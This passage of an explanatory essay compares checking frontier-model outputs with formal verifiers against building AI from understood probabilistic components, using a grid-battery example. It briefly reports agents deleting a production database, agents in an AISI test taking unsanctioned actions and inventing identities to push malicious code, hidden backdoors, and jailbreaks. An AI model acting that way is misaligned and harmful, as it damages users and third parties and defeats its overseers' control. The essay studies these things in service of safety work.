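# Checking untrusted frontier models or rebuilding AI from understood components: which route can compete

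## What the two routes are and what it means for one to be competitive

Research on provably safe AI aims to build systems that developers can show, by argument and proof and not only by testing, to stay within stated limits. Researchers who share that aim disagree about what to build. Some favour the checking route, in which people keep using frontier models, the most capable general AI models of their time, but act only on outputs that have passed a trusted check. Others favour the rebuilding route, in which engineers make AI afresh from components whose meaning and rules of combination they understand, so that they can work out how the whole system will behave. Systems from either route have to compete with AI from developers who take neither.

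The software that runs a large battery on an electricity grid could be built by either route. It decides each hour whether to charge the battery or sell power back, and the owner wants to profit from price differences without overheating the cells or running them flat. On the checking route, engineers give a frontier model the price records, the weather forecast and the battery's data sheet, and ask for tomorrow's schedule. They don't need to know how the model produces it. A separate program checks the schedule against a mathematical description of the battery and a written list of limits, and the battery follows the schedule only if a proof shows that it stays within those limits. Otherwise the model generates another schedule, or the battery falls back on a simple timetable. On the rebuilding route, the controller contains no frontier model. Engineers write equations for how charge and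 temperature respond to current, a price forecast with explicit probabilities, and a procedure that picks the most profitable schedule within the limits. If a schedule looks odd, they can trace it to a specific equation or forecast and correct that.

The people behind the two routes overlap a good deal. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) sets out the main form of the checking route, a family of designs that attach a quantitative safety guarantee to an AI system. Its co-authors include Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, and Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning in Montreal. Russell also gave the rebuilding route its best-known name, "well-founded AI". He used it in his July 2023 evidence to a US Senate subcommittee (*Written Testimony of Stuart Russell*), where he listed it as one of four threads of research,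 beside "formal oracle methods", which confine an AI to provably sound reasoning. The 2024 paper counts a 2022 work of Russell's among its central examples. The paper's definition is wide enough to include that work, because the guarantee attaches to any system that passes verification, however engineers built its internals. The paper also suggests replacing neural networks in key modules with conventional software that people can verify. So the disagreement is mostly about where to put the effort and how much of the work to leave to frontier models.

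### Why nobody takes a frontier model's word

Today's frontier models are large neural networks trained end to end. Developers choose a measure of success on a vast body of data, and an automatic procedure adjusts the parameters of the whole network until it scores well, without anyone deciding what any single parameter is for. Russell describes such a network as essentially a circuit with billions or trillions of adjustable parameters, and its training as quintillions of small random adjustments.

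Frontier models are called black boxes, which can mislead, because developers can look at every number inside them. But developers don't understand those numbers well enough to predict how the model will behave. On Russell's account, engineers of older AI systems worked out each part mathematically and could usually tell in advance whether a change would help. Neural networks alone do not account for this difference. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the world's best Go players, explores a tree of possible moves by a conventional method and uses neural networks as components for choosing branches and judging positions.

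An untrusted model is one whose output engineers do not accept without checking. They may be worried about mistakes. In April 2026 a coding agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the live database and backups of PocketOS, a firm that makes software for rental businesses, in nine seconds, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Claude-Powered AI Agent Deletes Production Database in 9 Seconds*. Or they may be worried about something closer to bad intent. *Incident Report* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes a hacking test in July 2026 in which agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. One agent invented false identities to press a software maintainer into accepting malicious code. The institute had left internet access on and misuse filters off, and it found no resulting harm. It could not establish how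 far the agent believed it was in a fictional scenario, and that uncertainty is reason enough to check the agent's code before running it.

Testing reduces the doubt but leaves much of it. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before release, yet users found ways round its safeguards within a day. Russell's research group found that Go programs rated more than 1,000 points above the best human could lose to an average player who adopted an unusual but legal style. Cryptographers have shown that whoever trains a network can hide a backdoor that no test will find without the trigger. Both camps are moving towards proof because of results like these.

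### Finding a proof and checking one

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program, or a plan, has a stated property in every case the mathematics covers. The statement of the property is the specification. Suppose the battery can hold 100 megawatt-hours and its maker wants the charge to stay between 10 and 90. Write *c*(*t*) for the charge at hour *t*. The specification is then one line: 10 ≤ *c*(*t*) ≤ 90 for every *t*. Suppose too that each hour the controller receives a requested change *r*(*t*) and applies the rule

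*c*(*t* + 1) = min(90, max(10, *c*(*t*) + *r*(*t*))).

Testing every schedule for a single day would mean trying 3²⁴ of them, about 282 billion, even with only three choices an hour (charge, discharge, wait). The proof takes two steps. First, the battery starts at 50, which is inside the limits. Second, whatever the request, taking the larger of 10 and the sum gives at least 10, and taking the smaller of that result and 90 gives at most 90, so the next hour's charge is also inside the limits. This holds for schedules of any length, whether the requests come from a frontier model, a random generator or a saboteur.

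The proof covers only the equation, though. If the cells leak charge in cold weather, the real battery can drop below 10 while the proof remains valid, which is why guaranteed-safe designs treat the description of the world as a separate component. The specification also doesn't mention temperature, so a battery that catches fire at a charge of 60 still meets it.

Every step in a formal proof applies one of a fixed set of rules (for example, from "A" and "if A then B", conclude "B"). This leaves no room for the misreadings and overlooked gaps that can occur when people read a proof in English. A program called the trusted kernel checks the steps in order and rejects the proof if any step does not follow by a rule. Checking takes no ingenuity, so the program can be small. Dalrymple and colleagues put it at a few hundred lines of human-written code, and add that the people relying on it need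 to understand those lines but neither the proof nor the system the proof is about. The kernel is called "trusted" because the whole result depends on it. A bug there can let a false claim through, whereas a bug in the software that searches for proofs wastes time.

Finding an answer is harder than checking it, as factoring shows. Someone looking for two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,633 can try the primes in order and will reach 89 on the twenty-fourth attempt. Someone given 89 and 97 can check them with one multiplication, no matter who supplied them. Doubling the number of digits roughly squares the number of trial divisions, while long multiplication takes only about four times as many steps. Faster ways to factor exist, but the published methods for ordinary computers still become far slower than multiplication as the numbers grow.

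Proofs are also much harder to find than to check. If every step offers ten plausible moves, there are 10²⁰ ways to write a twenty-step proof, and the kernel has to check only one of them. The checking route depends on this difference, because an untrusted model searches for the proof and a small trusted program checks it. Russell would have computer hardware check proofs too. Software would come with a proof of its own safety, a technique called proof-carrying code that dates from 1997, and the machine would run only software whose proof it could confirm.

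Checking is easy only when there is a formal statement to check, so a proof kernel cannot be used to judge whether a chatbot's advice was kind. Finding proofs has also been difficult. In 2024 Dalrymple and colleagues still described strong guarantees for even simple properties of software as a very high burden, because the work required highly specialised people.

### What competitiveness means

Comparing schemes for building advanced AI, Evan Hubinger remarked that a proposal to do nothing is also quite safe. Safety alone therefore cannot decide between the routes, and the literature calls what a developer gives up for safety a tax. Wiktionary's *alignment tax* traces the term to an August 2019 talk by the researcher Paul Christiano. He used it for what he would give up by insisting on an aligned AI, one that robustly tries to do what he wants, when a more competent AI was available. Christiano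 credited the idea to Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, who had framed it as delay. EA Forum's *alignment tax* dates Yudkowsky's page on the subject to February 2017. The Alignment Forum's *aligning adds time* preserves his proposition that a responsible project needs at least 50% longer than one cutting every corner, or two years longer, whichever is less. If the reckless project takes three years, the responsible one takes at least four and a half; if the reckless project takes ten, the responsible one takes at least twelve.

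LessWrong's *alignment tax* treats "safety tax" as a synonym and counts developer time, computing power and lost performance under both terms. Grouping these together is too coarse for comparing two routes, since a system can be cheap to build but finished late, or perform very well but only on a narrow range of tasks.

Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, distinguished training competitiveness from performance competitiveness, a split that later writers have mostly built on. A proposal is training-competitive if a team with a reasonable lead could use it to produce the AI without losing that lead. It is performance-competitive if the finished AI would do what people want advanced AI for, or in his phrase fill the "economic niches". *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) later recast the pair as implementation and performance competitiveness. Two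 months before Hubinger, Kokotajlo (2020), in *Three kinds of competitiveness*, had separated performance, cost and date. Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, made much the same distinctions in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*.

Four senses come out of this, each a comparison with an unchecked frontier model on the same job.

| Sense | Hubinger | Kokotajlo | *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* |
|---|---|---|---|
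| Cost of building | training competitiveness | cost-competitiveness, which includes running costs | development tax |
| Performance when finished | performance competitiveness | performance-competitiveness | performance tax |
| Time until ready | part of training competitiveness | date-competitiveness | time-to-deployment tax |
| Range of jobs | part of performance competitiveness | no separate term | no separate term |

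The cost of building is everything a developer spends before the system does useful work, including the labour of writing specifications. Leike roughly guessed that aligning InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained to follow instructions, cost 5–20% as much as developing GPT-3, the model underneath it. A developer pays for thorough testing again with every new system, but Dalrymple and colleagues argue that specifications and verification tools could be reused across many systems. A method that is very expensive for the first system may therefore be cheap for later ones.

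Performance is how well the finished system does its job for a given running cost. Leike converts lost quality into money by asking how much extra computation the safer system needs to catch up. If it must always produce two answers and keep the better one, the tax is 100%. The same calculation works for a checker. If a fraction *p* of a model's schedules pass, and each attempt is independent of the last, the model needs an average of 1/*p* attempts to produce a schedule the battery can use. The tax is then 1/*p* − 1, not counting the checker's own computation. That is 100% if half the schedules pass and about 11% if nine in ten do. Leike thought even 10% might be prohibitive between rival language models, because their customers can switch so easily.

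Time until ready is the delay before anyone can use the system. According to Leike, OpenAI's alignment work on GPT-3 took about nine months, and the same steps later took three months because the team could reuse data and code.

The range of jobs is the set of tasks the system can take on at all. Hubinger treats this as part of performance, but a system can excel at one task and still have a narrow range. A purpose-built controller might beat every frontier model at scheduling a battery and be useless for reading a supply contract. The checking route is also limited to jobs for which somebody can write a specification. Engineers routinely write them for automatic controllers, but a specification for "never give harmful advice" is much harder to write.

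These measures fit the checking route better than the rebuilding route. Leike's performance tax compares an aligned model with an unaligned baseline, which for the checking route can be the same frontier model with its checker switched off. An AI made from understood components has no such counterpart, so it has to be compared with somebody else's product. Hubinger's survey leaves out proposals that abandon current machine learning altogether, so applying his terms to the rebuilding route extends them beyond the cases he wrote them for.

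How much each sense of "competitive" matters depends on the contest. Kokotajlo imagines a world in which some level of capability sets off very rapid self-improvement, so a project whose system is twice as capable at half the price still loses if it finishes 100 days late. If AI instead spreads through the economy over decades, he thinks the date hardly matters and that cost and performance settle the outcome. A utility buying battery software is much closer to the slow case and can wait a year for a better controller, but a laboratory that believes its rivals are months from a decisive lead will not feel able to wait.

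## The case for keeping frontier models and checking what they produce

A developer on the checking route hopes to use the newest frontier model without having to trust it. A 2024 design by Dalrymple and colleagues puts three parts between the frontier model and the world. The world model is a mathematical description of what would happen if somebody acted on the AI's output. The safety specification is a mathematical statement of which effects are acceptable. The verifier establishes whether the output meets the specification, relative to the world model.

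### One schedule, step by step

Take the grid battery again, with 50 megawatt-hours in it and limits of 10 and 90. This time no rule clamps the requests, so the schedule has to be safe as it stands, and the cells leak. Engineers have measured losses of up to 0.5 megawatt-hours an hour but can't predict them more closely than that. Their world model is

*c*(*t* + 1) = *c*(*t*) + *r*(*t*) − *l*(*t*), with 0 ≤ *l*(*t*) ≤ 0.5,

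where *r* is the requested change and *l* is the leak. The frontier model proposes a schedule for the next 24 hours: buy power overnight, sell it in the evening. If nothing leaked, 18 megawatt-hours would remain at hour 20. According to the world model the battery could have lost as much as 10 by then, so the charge may be anywhere from 8 to 18, and the specification allows nothing below 10. The verifier rejects the schedule and returns a counterexample, a leak of 0.5 in every hour. On its next attempt the frontier model sells 3 megawatt-hours less. The worst case is now 11, the verifier issues a proof certificate (a record that lets anyone check the result by machine), and the battery follows the schedule. The 3 megawatt-hours that stay unsold are part of the safety tax.

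Dalrymple and colleagues define the whole system as a tuple ⟨π, *m*, ψ, *V*⟩. The policy π is the rule by which the AI picks its actions. The world model *m* takes a state and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next. Engineers can use the set to allow for what they don't know, as they did with the leak. The specification ψ assigns the policy a number between 0 and 1, such as the lowest probability, across all the possibilities *m* allows, that the charge stays within its limits all day. The verifier *V* computes or estimates that number, and the owner decides beforehand which values are good enough, say 0.9999 or more.

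That number is only as reliable as the world model. If the world model is wrong with probability at most ε in each step, a policy proved safe over *n* steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε at one in ten thousand per hour, this bound is 99.8% for a day but only about 42% for a year, so certificates suit short periods. Short periods also let the operators use more of the battery's charge. To pass the verifier a day ahead, a schedule must plan to have at least 20 megawatt-hours left at hour 20. If the operators measure the charge at hour 16 and verify only the next four hours, that minimum falls to 12.

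### Monitors and backup controllers

A runtime monitor compares measurements with the world model. If the battery loses 0.8 megawatt-hours in one freezing hour, the world model has failed, and every certificate that relied on it is no longer valid. Switching the system off isn't always safe (a self-driving car on a motorway still has to be steered), so the design includes a backup controller, which performs worse but has a proof that needs weaker assumptions. The battery's backup might stop trading and top the charge up to 50 at a rate of 5 megawatt-hours an hour, with a proof that covers leaks of up to 2.

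The handover has to come while the backup can still succeed. Control engineers have a standard arrangement for this, the simplex architecture, in which a high-performance controller runs until a switching rule gives control to a proven one. *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (2025) describes it as widely adopted and notes that recent versions treat the controllers as black boxes. Nora Ammann, a co-author of the 2024 paper, used it in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025) to answer the objection that guarantees are not useful if they cover only short periods. The verifier has to show that the backup could still recover from the battery's state after the next step or two, not that the frontier model's plan is safe for the whole day. With 20 megawatt-hours left, a request to sell 7 passes this test, but a request to sell 10 fails because a leak of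 2 would leave 8.

*A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids* (Damare, Roy and colleagues, 2022) describes such a system for a small simulated microgrid with solar panels, a diesel generator and a battery. A neural network controlled the voltage of the solar panels, with a conventional controller as backup. The switching rule came from a barrier certificate, a function that is negative in every unsafe state and that the conventional controller provably keeps from falling below zero. Every 3.2 milliseconds, the rule tested whether the neural network's next action might bring the voltage to a level the conventional controller could not handle.

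To test whether the rule was too cautious, the team connected a deliberately bad controller that kept raising the voltage. On average, the rule switched about three steps before the voltage would have exceeded its limit, so it left little of the allowed range unused. In the simplest configuration, the trained network settled the voltage in 68 milliseconds on average, compared with 102 for the conventional controller, and never triggered the switch. The operator therefore got the network's performance and kept the conventional controller's proof. The test was narrow, because each run lasted only ten seconds and the team left out runs in which the battery switches between charging and discharging, which changes the equations.

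### Four jobs for a black box

In this design, a frontier model can propose actions, search for proofs, write world models and draft specifications. Some of these jobs have much stronger checks than others.

Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Speculative Execution for Untrusted AI Agents*, tested a verifier that checks proposed actions for a battery serving household demand. The proposals came from six language models, all small by frontier standards, and from several other sources, some of them hostile. When a model with 12 billion parameters ran the battery directly, it broke a constraint in 98% of episodes. With checking, a trusted program simulated four proposed actions at a time and kept the longest sequence, starting from the first action, that was both safe and cheap enough. If no sequence qualified, a conventional optimiser chose the next action. No violations occurred,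 even with an adversary that knew how the checker worked and replanned at every step to cause one.

Proof search has the strongest check, the trusted kernel. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), a programme plan for the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), extends the idea to certificates in general. An algorithm is "certifying" if its answer comes with enough extra information for a very simple program to confirm it.

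A frontier model can draft a world model's equations from data sheets, spreadsheets and scientific papers, but no kernel can establish that real cells leak at most 0.5 megawatt-hours an hour. Kang and Kim (2026) make the general point in *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* that a program can settle whether a proof is valid, because that depends only on axioms and definitions, whereas the true probability of an event depends on the world. To check a world model, engineers have to rely on experts who read the equations, on tests against measurements and, once the battery is running, on the monitor.

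Specifications also need human judgement, though Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that an AI could help by finding cases where two drafts give different results. Suppose one draft requires the charge to be within limits at the end of each hour and another requires it at every moment. A schedule in which the charge dips to 6 megawatt-hours at 5:30 and is back within limits by 6:00 passes the first draft and fails the second. The owner can look at that schedule and say which rule they meant without reading any formal logic.

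### Which rungs admit AI-made parts

Dalrymple and colleagues rank the possible versions of each component by how much safety they would provide if they worked. The ranking for world models has six levels.

| Level | World model | What an AI can supply |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; the assumptions stay implicit in the training data | Everything, unexamined |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | The whole simulator |
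| 2 | A learned generator of causal models, which people test by whether it gives enough credence to models that scientists have proposed | The models, with tests but no full audit |
| 3 | Causal models with explicit probabilities that experts have fully audited | Drafts for the audit |
| 4 | Models with a proof that they are sound simplifications of physical law | Drafts and proofs |
| 5 | None needed, because the specification holds in every possible world | Proofs |

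The battery's leak equation reaches level 3 once experts have audited it. Level 5 suits claims about the controller's own output, such as that it never requests more than 20 megawatts. Language models that write probabilistic programs (programs that state how uncertain events give rise to data) could reach level 2, 3 or possibly 4, according to the paper, depending on how thoroughly people audit the result. One system can mix levels, with strict models of its sensors and looser ones of its customers. Human behaviour is hardest to model, since an accurate and readable model of a person would amount to a general AI. The paper's alternative is to list everything people might do and require safety in every case. For the battery, that could mean any demand from zero to the line's capacity.

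Verifiers have eleven rungs.

| Level | Verifier | What an AI can supply |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No quantitative guarantee | – |
| 1–3 | Ad hoc tests, then a standard set, then randomised tests built from templates | Test cases |
| 4–5 | Automated search for inputs that cause failures, at level 5 using the system's internal states as well | Attacks |
| 6–7 | Probabilistic inference that would cover every input if it ran forever, at level 7 starting where failures seem likeliest | Guidance for the search |
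| 8 | The same, with a figure for how much remains uncovered at any time | Guidance for the search |
| 9 | A bound that the true probability of failure cannot exceed, including proof that it is zero | The whole proof |
| 10 | The same, with a proof short enough for people to read and check | A short proof |

According to the 2024 paper, strong guarantees need level 8 or above. In his ARIA plan, Dalrymple also accepted level 7, provided the search looks for the worst case. But if a level 7 search finds no failure after an hour, the operator still can't tell how much it has missed. At level 9, an AI can write the entire proof because the kernel checks it. According to the paper, formal proofs don't need level 10.

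An AI's own estimate that a schedule is safe does not reach these upper levels, even if the estimate is usually right. Zhou and colleagues explain that a learned predictor accurate to within 0.5 megawatt-hours might put the lowest charge at 10.2 when the exact calculation gives 9.9, letting an unsafe schedule through. Operators can prevent this by adding the full error as a safety margin, but then somebody has to prove how large the error can be.

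Specifications have their own scale, from 0 to 7. A plain-language rule that a black-box AI interprets is at level 2, hand-written limits such as the battery's are at level 3, and a specification that an AI has assembled from human-audited parts is at level 5.

### The toolkit ARIA is building

Today's proof software is designed for people who write one proof at a time. ARIA's £59 million programme, which runs to the end of 2027, is building tools for large numbers of AI agents working in parallel. *Safeguarded AI*, the thesis Ammann wrote in May 2026 as the programme's new director, sets out the design. ARIA had already moved money from fine-tuning models to tools.

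The planned toolkit starts with storage. Programs, specifications and proofs are usually kept in text files, which an agent has to read and interpret. The toolkit would store them as structured objects, so an agent could retrieve only the part of a world model that concerns cell temperature. Agents could also work on separate branches and merge them later. If one agent raises the battery's charging rate while another lowers its temperature limit, a comparison of text files may show no conflict, because the edits are in different places. The toolkit would report the constraint that the two changes together violate.

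The database can also require a proof with every new entry. Anything stored as a theorem is then true, as long as the proof checker and its axioms are sound, and the system doesn't have to recheck old facts when new ones are added. The checker runs in parallel and close to the language model, so a failed attempt takes little time. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2025), a call for proposals, asked for a counterexample or an informative error message whenever verification fails, and for support for many kinds of proof, including those in Lean, a language for machine-checked mathematics. Fast checks and useful error messages directly affect the safety tax, because they shorten each attempt and should raise the share of proposals that pass.

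For some systems, such as a power grid under a neural controller, a conventional proof may be out of reach. Here Ammann favours certificates, compact mathematical objects whose existence implies the desired property. The classic example is a Lyapunov function, which shows that a system settles down. Let *x* be the distance of a voltage from its target and *y* the rate at which *x* changes, and suppose

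d*x*/d*t* = *y* and d*y*/d*t* = −*x* − *y*.

To prove that the voltage always returns to its target, it is enough to find a quantity that is positive everywhere except at the target and always falling. The obvious guess, *x*² + *y*², falls at a rate of 2*y*², which is zero whenever *y* is zero, so it doesn't meet the test. A less obvious choice is

*L* = 3*x*² + 2*xy* + 2*y*².

The function *L* = 3*x*² + 2*xy* + 2*y*² equals 2*x*² + (*x* + *y*)² + *y*², so it is positive away from the target. Its derivative is d*L*/d*t* = −2*x*² − 2*y*², so it also falls everywhere away from the target. The coefficients 3, 2 and 2 take search or experience to find, but only a minute to check.

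For larger systems, engineers can train a neural network to serve as the certificate, but checking it then takes more work. Damare and colleagues implemented one such method, in which an optimisation program looks for states where the network fails as a certificate and the engineers train it further on those states. In their experiments they used polynomials, and even these grew from 41 terms with one power source to 67 with two and 92 with three. *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* describes checking the certificate while the system is running. Checking a certificate is still easier than finding one, but the work increases with the size of the system, and a national grid has far more than three power sources.

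### Whether checked systems can keep up

Dalrymple and colleagues expect such systems to remain competitive with AI that has no guarantee. Their case depends on the savings from reuse and on the premises that the design can use any model, that better models make checking easier, and that a world model can be simpler than a good policy.

The guarantee doesn't depend on how the core AI was made, so an operator can switch to a better model as soon as a laboratory releases one and keep the same verifier. Kang and Kim prove that in any loop where an AI proposes answers and a program checks them, an accepted answer is correct whatever proposed it, and a better proposer finds more of the answers within a given budget. Zhou and colleagues measured the benefit on a larger problem, deciding which power plants to run. With a language model of 8 billion parameters making proposals, the checked system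 ran 2.96 times as fast as one that called the optimiser at every step, at 2.1% extra cost. With a standard rule of thumb making the proposals instead, it ran 1.79 times as fast, with the same guarantee.

This premise does more to secure safety than performance. Kang and Kim also prove that, for open-ended problems such as finding proofs, any loop with a limited budget will give up on infinitely many questions that do have answers. A rejected plan may therefore be safe, and the customer still loses its value. When Zhou and colleagues' adversary supplied the proposals, the system stayed safe but the time savings disappeared. Their optimiser could also have solved the whole problem alone, so the language model added speed but no new ability. Where a frontier model can do something that no trusted program can, the backup may be far worse than the model, and every rejection will reduce performance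 more.

A new model's full range of abilities doesn't carry over either. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, a critic who attended the workshop where the 2024 paper took shape, complained in a comment on Ammann's reply that advocates use well-understood, closed domains to argue that the method is feasible, but AI in general to argue that it is important. Another commenter asked what fraction of economically valuable work the method could cover. Ammann accepts that it doesn't suit chatbots, and recommends it for electrical grids, supply chains and managing research. She argues that one general workflow could cover many domains by producing many narrow systems. That is plausible, but each new domain needs its own world model and specification before the newest frontier model is useful there.

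Better models should also make proving and modelling easier. For proving, this was a forecast in 2024 and has since come true. In October 2026 OpenAI released more than 700 mathematical manuscripts written by an AI, many with versions in Lean, as Kang and Kim recount. Proving improves quickly because the kernel checks every attempt immediately, and developers can train models on the results. Modelling has no such check. Andrew Dickson, whose critique Ammann quotes, argued that many of the greatest difficulties arise in modelling and specification, before any proving starts. Ammann expects AI assistants to speed up this work too, but wants people to audit what the assistants write, because full automation would let through the AI's mistakes or deliberate deception. Auditing may then limit how fast the work can go. If engineers need a month to read the equations a frontier model drafts for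 a grid, cutting the drafting time from an hour to a minute saves almost nothing. ARIA is funding better interfaces for auditors for this reason.

The remaining premise is that a world model can be simpler than a good policy. The rules of chess fit on a page, but nobody has written out a strong player's skill in readable form. Dalrymple and colleagues infer that it may be much easier to build an understandable world model than an understandable policy that performs well. The battery is another example, since a few equations describe charge and leakage, while profitable trading depends on weather, prices and rivals. A thermostat is a counterexample, because its policy is a single line, while an accurate model of heat moving through a house is long. The authors concede that the comparison is "ultimately an empirical question" for each domain.

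Even in chess, where the rules are simple, only some questions are easy to answer. A program that has the rules can quickly check whether a move is legal. To show that a move doesn't lose, it may have to follow every line of play, and with thirty choices per turn there are about 590 trillion lines over ten turns. The premise therefore works best where safety can be checked as directly as the legality of a chess move. The battery's limits can be checked this way because they don't include prices.

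World models can stay simple partly because they may be loose. Ammann notes that a model that only places a temperature below 50 can be accurate without being exact. Hatfield-Dodds called it "risible" to claim that such models could be both sound and informative, and the battery example illustrates his concern. If engineers could only bound the leak at 3 megawatt-hours an hour, a day-long certificate would require a planned charge of at least 82 megawatt-hours at the end of the day, and the battery could hardly sell anything. With a bound of 0.5, it could trade. Loose models are therefore more useful where the available science can set tighter bounds, which favours physics over human behaviour. Any guarantee is also conditional on the world model, and runtime monitoring tests that condition, although Hatfield-Dodds thought monitoring would be pointless for anyone who really had a guarantee.

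The chess argument does not favour frontier models in particular. Dalrymple and colleagues made it against extracting a readable policy from a trained network. A controller made of understood parts can use the same simple equations to search for its own schedule, and Dalrymple and colleagues note that conventional planning programs can produce plans that are correct by construction. Zhou and colleagues' optimiser does much the same for their battery. A simple world model that is enough to check a frontier model's schedule may also be enough to compute a good one without a frontier model.

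## The case for building AI from components with known meaning

A controller that works out its own schedule from a few equations is a small example of what Russell calls well-founded AI. In his Senate testimony, he defined well-founded systems as built on "a rigorous, decomposable semantic substrate", such as logic or probability, so that people can derive the properties of the whole agent from its components and how they fit together. In an interview for AI2050's *Community Perspective*, he said less technically that "well-founded" means people can understand rigorously how a system works, what it knows, what it wants and what it will do.

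A semantic substrate is a language in which every expression has an exact meaning. In logic, a sentence is either true or false in every possible situation. In probability theory, a model assigns each possible situation a probability. A system is "decomposable" if engineers can take it apart and each piece is still a claim they can test without the rest. They can then derive the properties of the whole system, as with the battery's clamped charging rule, where two steps of arithmetic showed what the controller could do over any number of hours.

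The project statement, AI2050's *Stuart Russell*, describes an "alternative bet" to deep learning that combines probabilistic programming languages, a theory of how to design agents from components, and formal verification. Russell works on it with two Berkeley colleagues, Sanjit Seshia and Alvin Cheung. They hypothesize that general-purpose AI has to know things and reason with what it knows. The example is LIGO, the observatory that detected gravitational waves. Its inventors needed physics, and they couldn't have learned the design by looking at billions of earlier detectors. The mathematics that OpenAI's AI has since produced weakens this as a claim about the limits of trained networks. But the case for readable knowledge doesn't depend on that claim, because people can't correct a mistake in a network's physics if they can't find it, however capable the network becomes.

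### A probabilistic program, worked through

Staton (2025), in *Probabilistic Programming and Machine Learning*, separates the statistical model, which an engineer writes as a program, from the inference algorithm, which does the reasoning back from data to causes. Take a railway tunnel in an area with occasional earthquakes and two seismic stations nearby. The whole model is two lines long:

```
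Earthquake ~ Boolean(0.01)
Report(station) ~ if Earthquake then Boolean(0.9) else Boolean(0.05)
```

The sign ~ means that the value is drawn at random. An earthquake occurs on any given day with probability 0.01. A station reports a real earthquake with probability 0.9 and gives a false report with probability 0.05.

With two stations there are eight kinds of day, because an earthquake may or may not happen and each station may or may not report one. The program gives each kind a probability. An earthquake that both stations report has probability 0.01 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.0081. A day with no earthquake and two false reports has probability 0.99 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.002475. Once both stations have reported an earthquake, only these two kinds of day remain possible, and the probability of an earthquake is 0.0081 / (0.0081 + 0.002475), or about 0.77. If one station has reported an earthquake and the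 other's data are missing, the same method gives 0.009 / (0.009 + 0.0495), or about 0.15. This is low because earthquakes are so rare here that a station's false reports outnumber its true ones by more than five to one.

A seismologist can argue with any of this. If the station's records show false reports on 2% of days and not 5%, she changes one number, and a single report then gives a probability of 0.31. She may also object to the structure. The program treats the two stations as independent, but a storm can shake both. Suppose storms come on 3% of days and always set off both stations, and that other disturbances cause false reports with probability 0.02:

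```
Earthquake ~ Boolean(0.01)
Storm ~ Boolean(0.03)
Report(station) ~ if Storm then true
                  else if Earthquake then Boolean(0.9)
                  else Boolean(0.02)
```

Each station still gives a false report about 5% of the time, and one report still leaves the probability of an earthquake at about 0.16. But two reports now raise it only to 0.21, compared with 0.77 in the old model. Nearly all of the difference comes from how the model joins the stations, which is why Russell's definition includes composition as well as components.

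Experts can't argue this way about whether a neural network's weights are correct. The version of ChatGPT that Russell described to the Senate had 175 billion of them. An engineer can read any one, say 0.0137, but no seismologist could tell her whether it should be 0.02, because it isn't a claim about earthquakes or anything else in particular. If the network treats pairs of reports as stronger evidence than they are, the usual remedy is to train it more on data from stormy days, then test whether that worked and what else it changed.

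Short programs can describe much larger situations than this one. Russell's slides *Safe AI* include a program of about six statements for catching people who run many accounts under false names. It assumes that there are typically about a thousand people, though there might be ten or a hundred thousand, and that about 95% of them are honest. An honest person has one login and a dishonest one typically has a hundred. Logins with the same dishonest owner nearly always recommend each other if they trade. Given a record of trades and recommendations, the inference algorithm works out which logins probably belong to the same person, and nobody has to enter the number of people.

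Inference is the computationally demanding part. Eight kinds of day are easy to list, but with forty stations there are about 2.2 trillion. The tunnel model is regular enough to allow shortcuts, but inference algorithms generally have to sample the likelier possibilities and give approximate answers. Even an exactly stated model can produce a wrong number if the sampling misses something, so any proof about the system has to cover the algorithm too.

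### From a model to an agent

In Russell's slides, a knowledge-based agent has a store of knowledge and an estimate of the current state of the world. Perception updates the estimate, deliberation over possible futures turns it into plans, and learning revises the knowledge. The agent can also act directly on what it senses when there is no time to deliberate. In the tunnel example, the short program is the knowledge, 0.15 or 0.77 is the estimate, and the plan is to close the tunnel for inspection or leave it open.

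The agent's goal is also a component, and Russell would deliberately leave the agent uncertain about it. In October 2026 OpenAI held back a model it had planned to call GPT-6.1 Astra, because it feared the model's goals did not match human interests. InternetUA's *Повністю узгодити ШІ з людськими інтересами неможливо* (2026) reports Russell's comment that machines that know exactly what people want are an unattainable aim. He had used the term "value alignment" since 2014 and now regretted it. His alternative is the assistance game, a mathematical problem in which the machine's payoff is the human's payoff, but the machine doesn't know what that payoff is and has to learn it from what people do.

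Suppose closing the tunnel means a loss of 1 unit for the railway. Leaving a damaged tunnel open means a loss of either 4 or 20, depending on how much the operator minds the risk. The agent considers both equally likely, so the average is 12. Asking the operator adds a loss of 0.1 from the delay. After one report, the chance of damage is 0.15, so leaving the tunnel open has an expected loss of 0.15 × 12, or about 1.8, compared with 1 for closing it. If the agent asks first, it can leave the tunnel open when the answer is 4, for an expected loss of 0.6, and close it when the answer is 20, for a loss of 1. These average 0.8, or 0.9 with the delay, so asking is the best choice. After two reports, leaving the tunnel open has an expected loss of at least 3 whatever the operator would answer, so the agent closes it without asking. The agent's decision about when to ask follows from its uncertainty,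 without a separate rule. Russell derives a machine's willingness to let people switch it off in much the same way.

The result depends on how accurately the agent models the operator. An agent that is wrongly certain the cost is 4 sees no value in asking and leaves the tunnel open after one report. In the talk *AI: What If We Succeed?*, Russell (2024) included among the unsolved problems the irrationality of real people, how one machine should serve many people, and the risk that it will manipulate their preferences to make them easier to satisfy. At the time, his colleagues' programs for solving assistance games could help a player build things in Minecraft.

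### Learned parts and formal oracles

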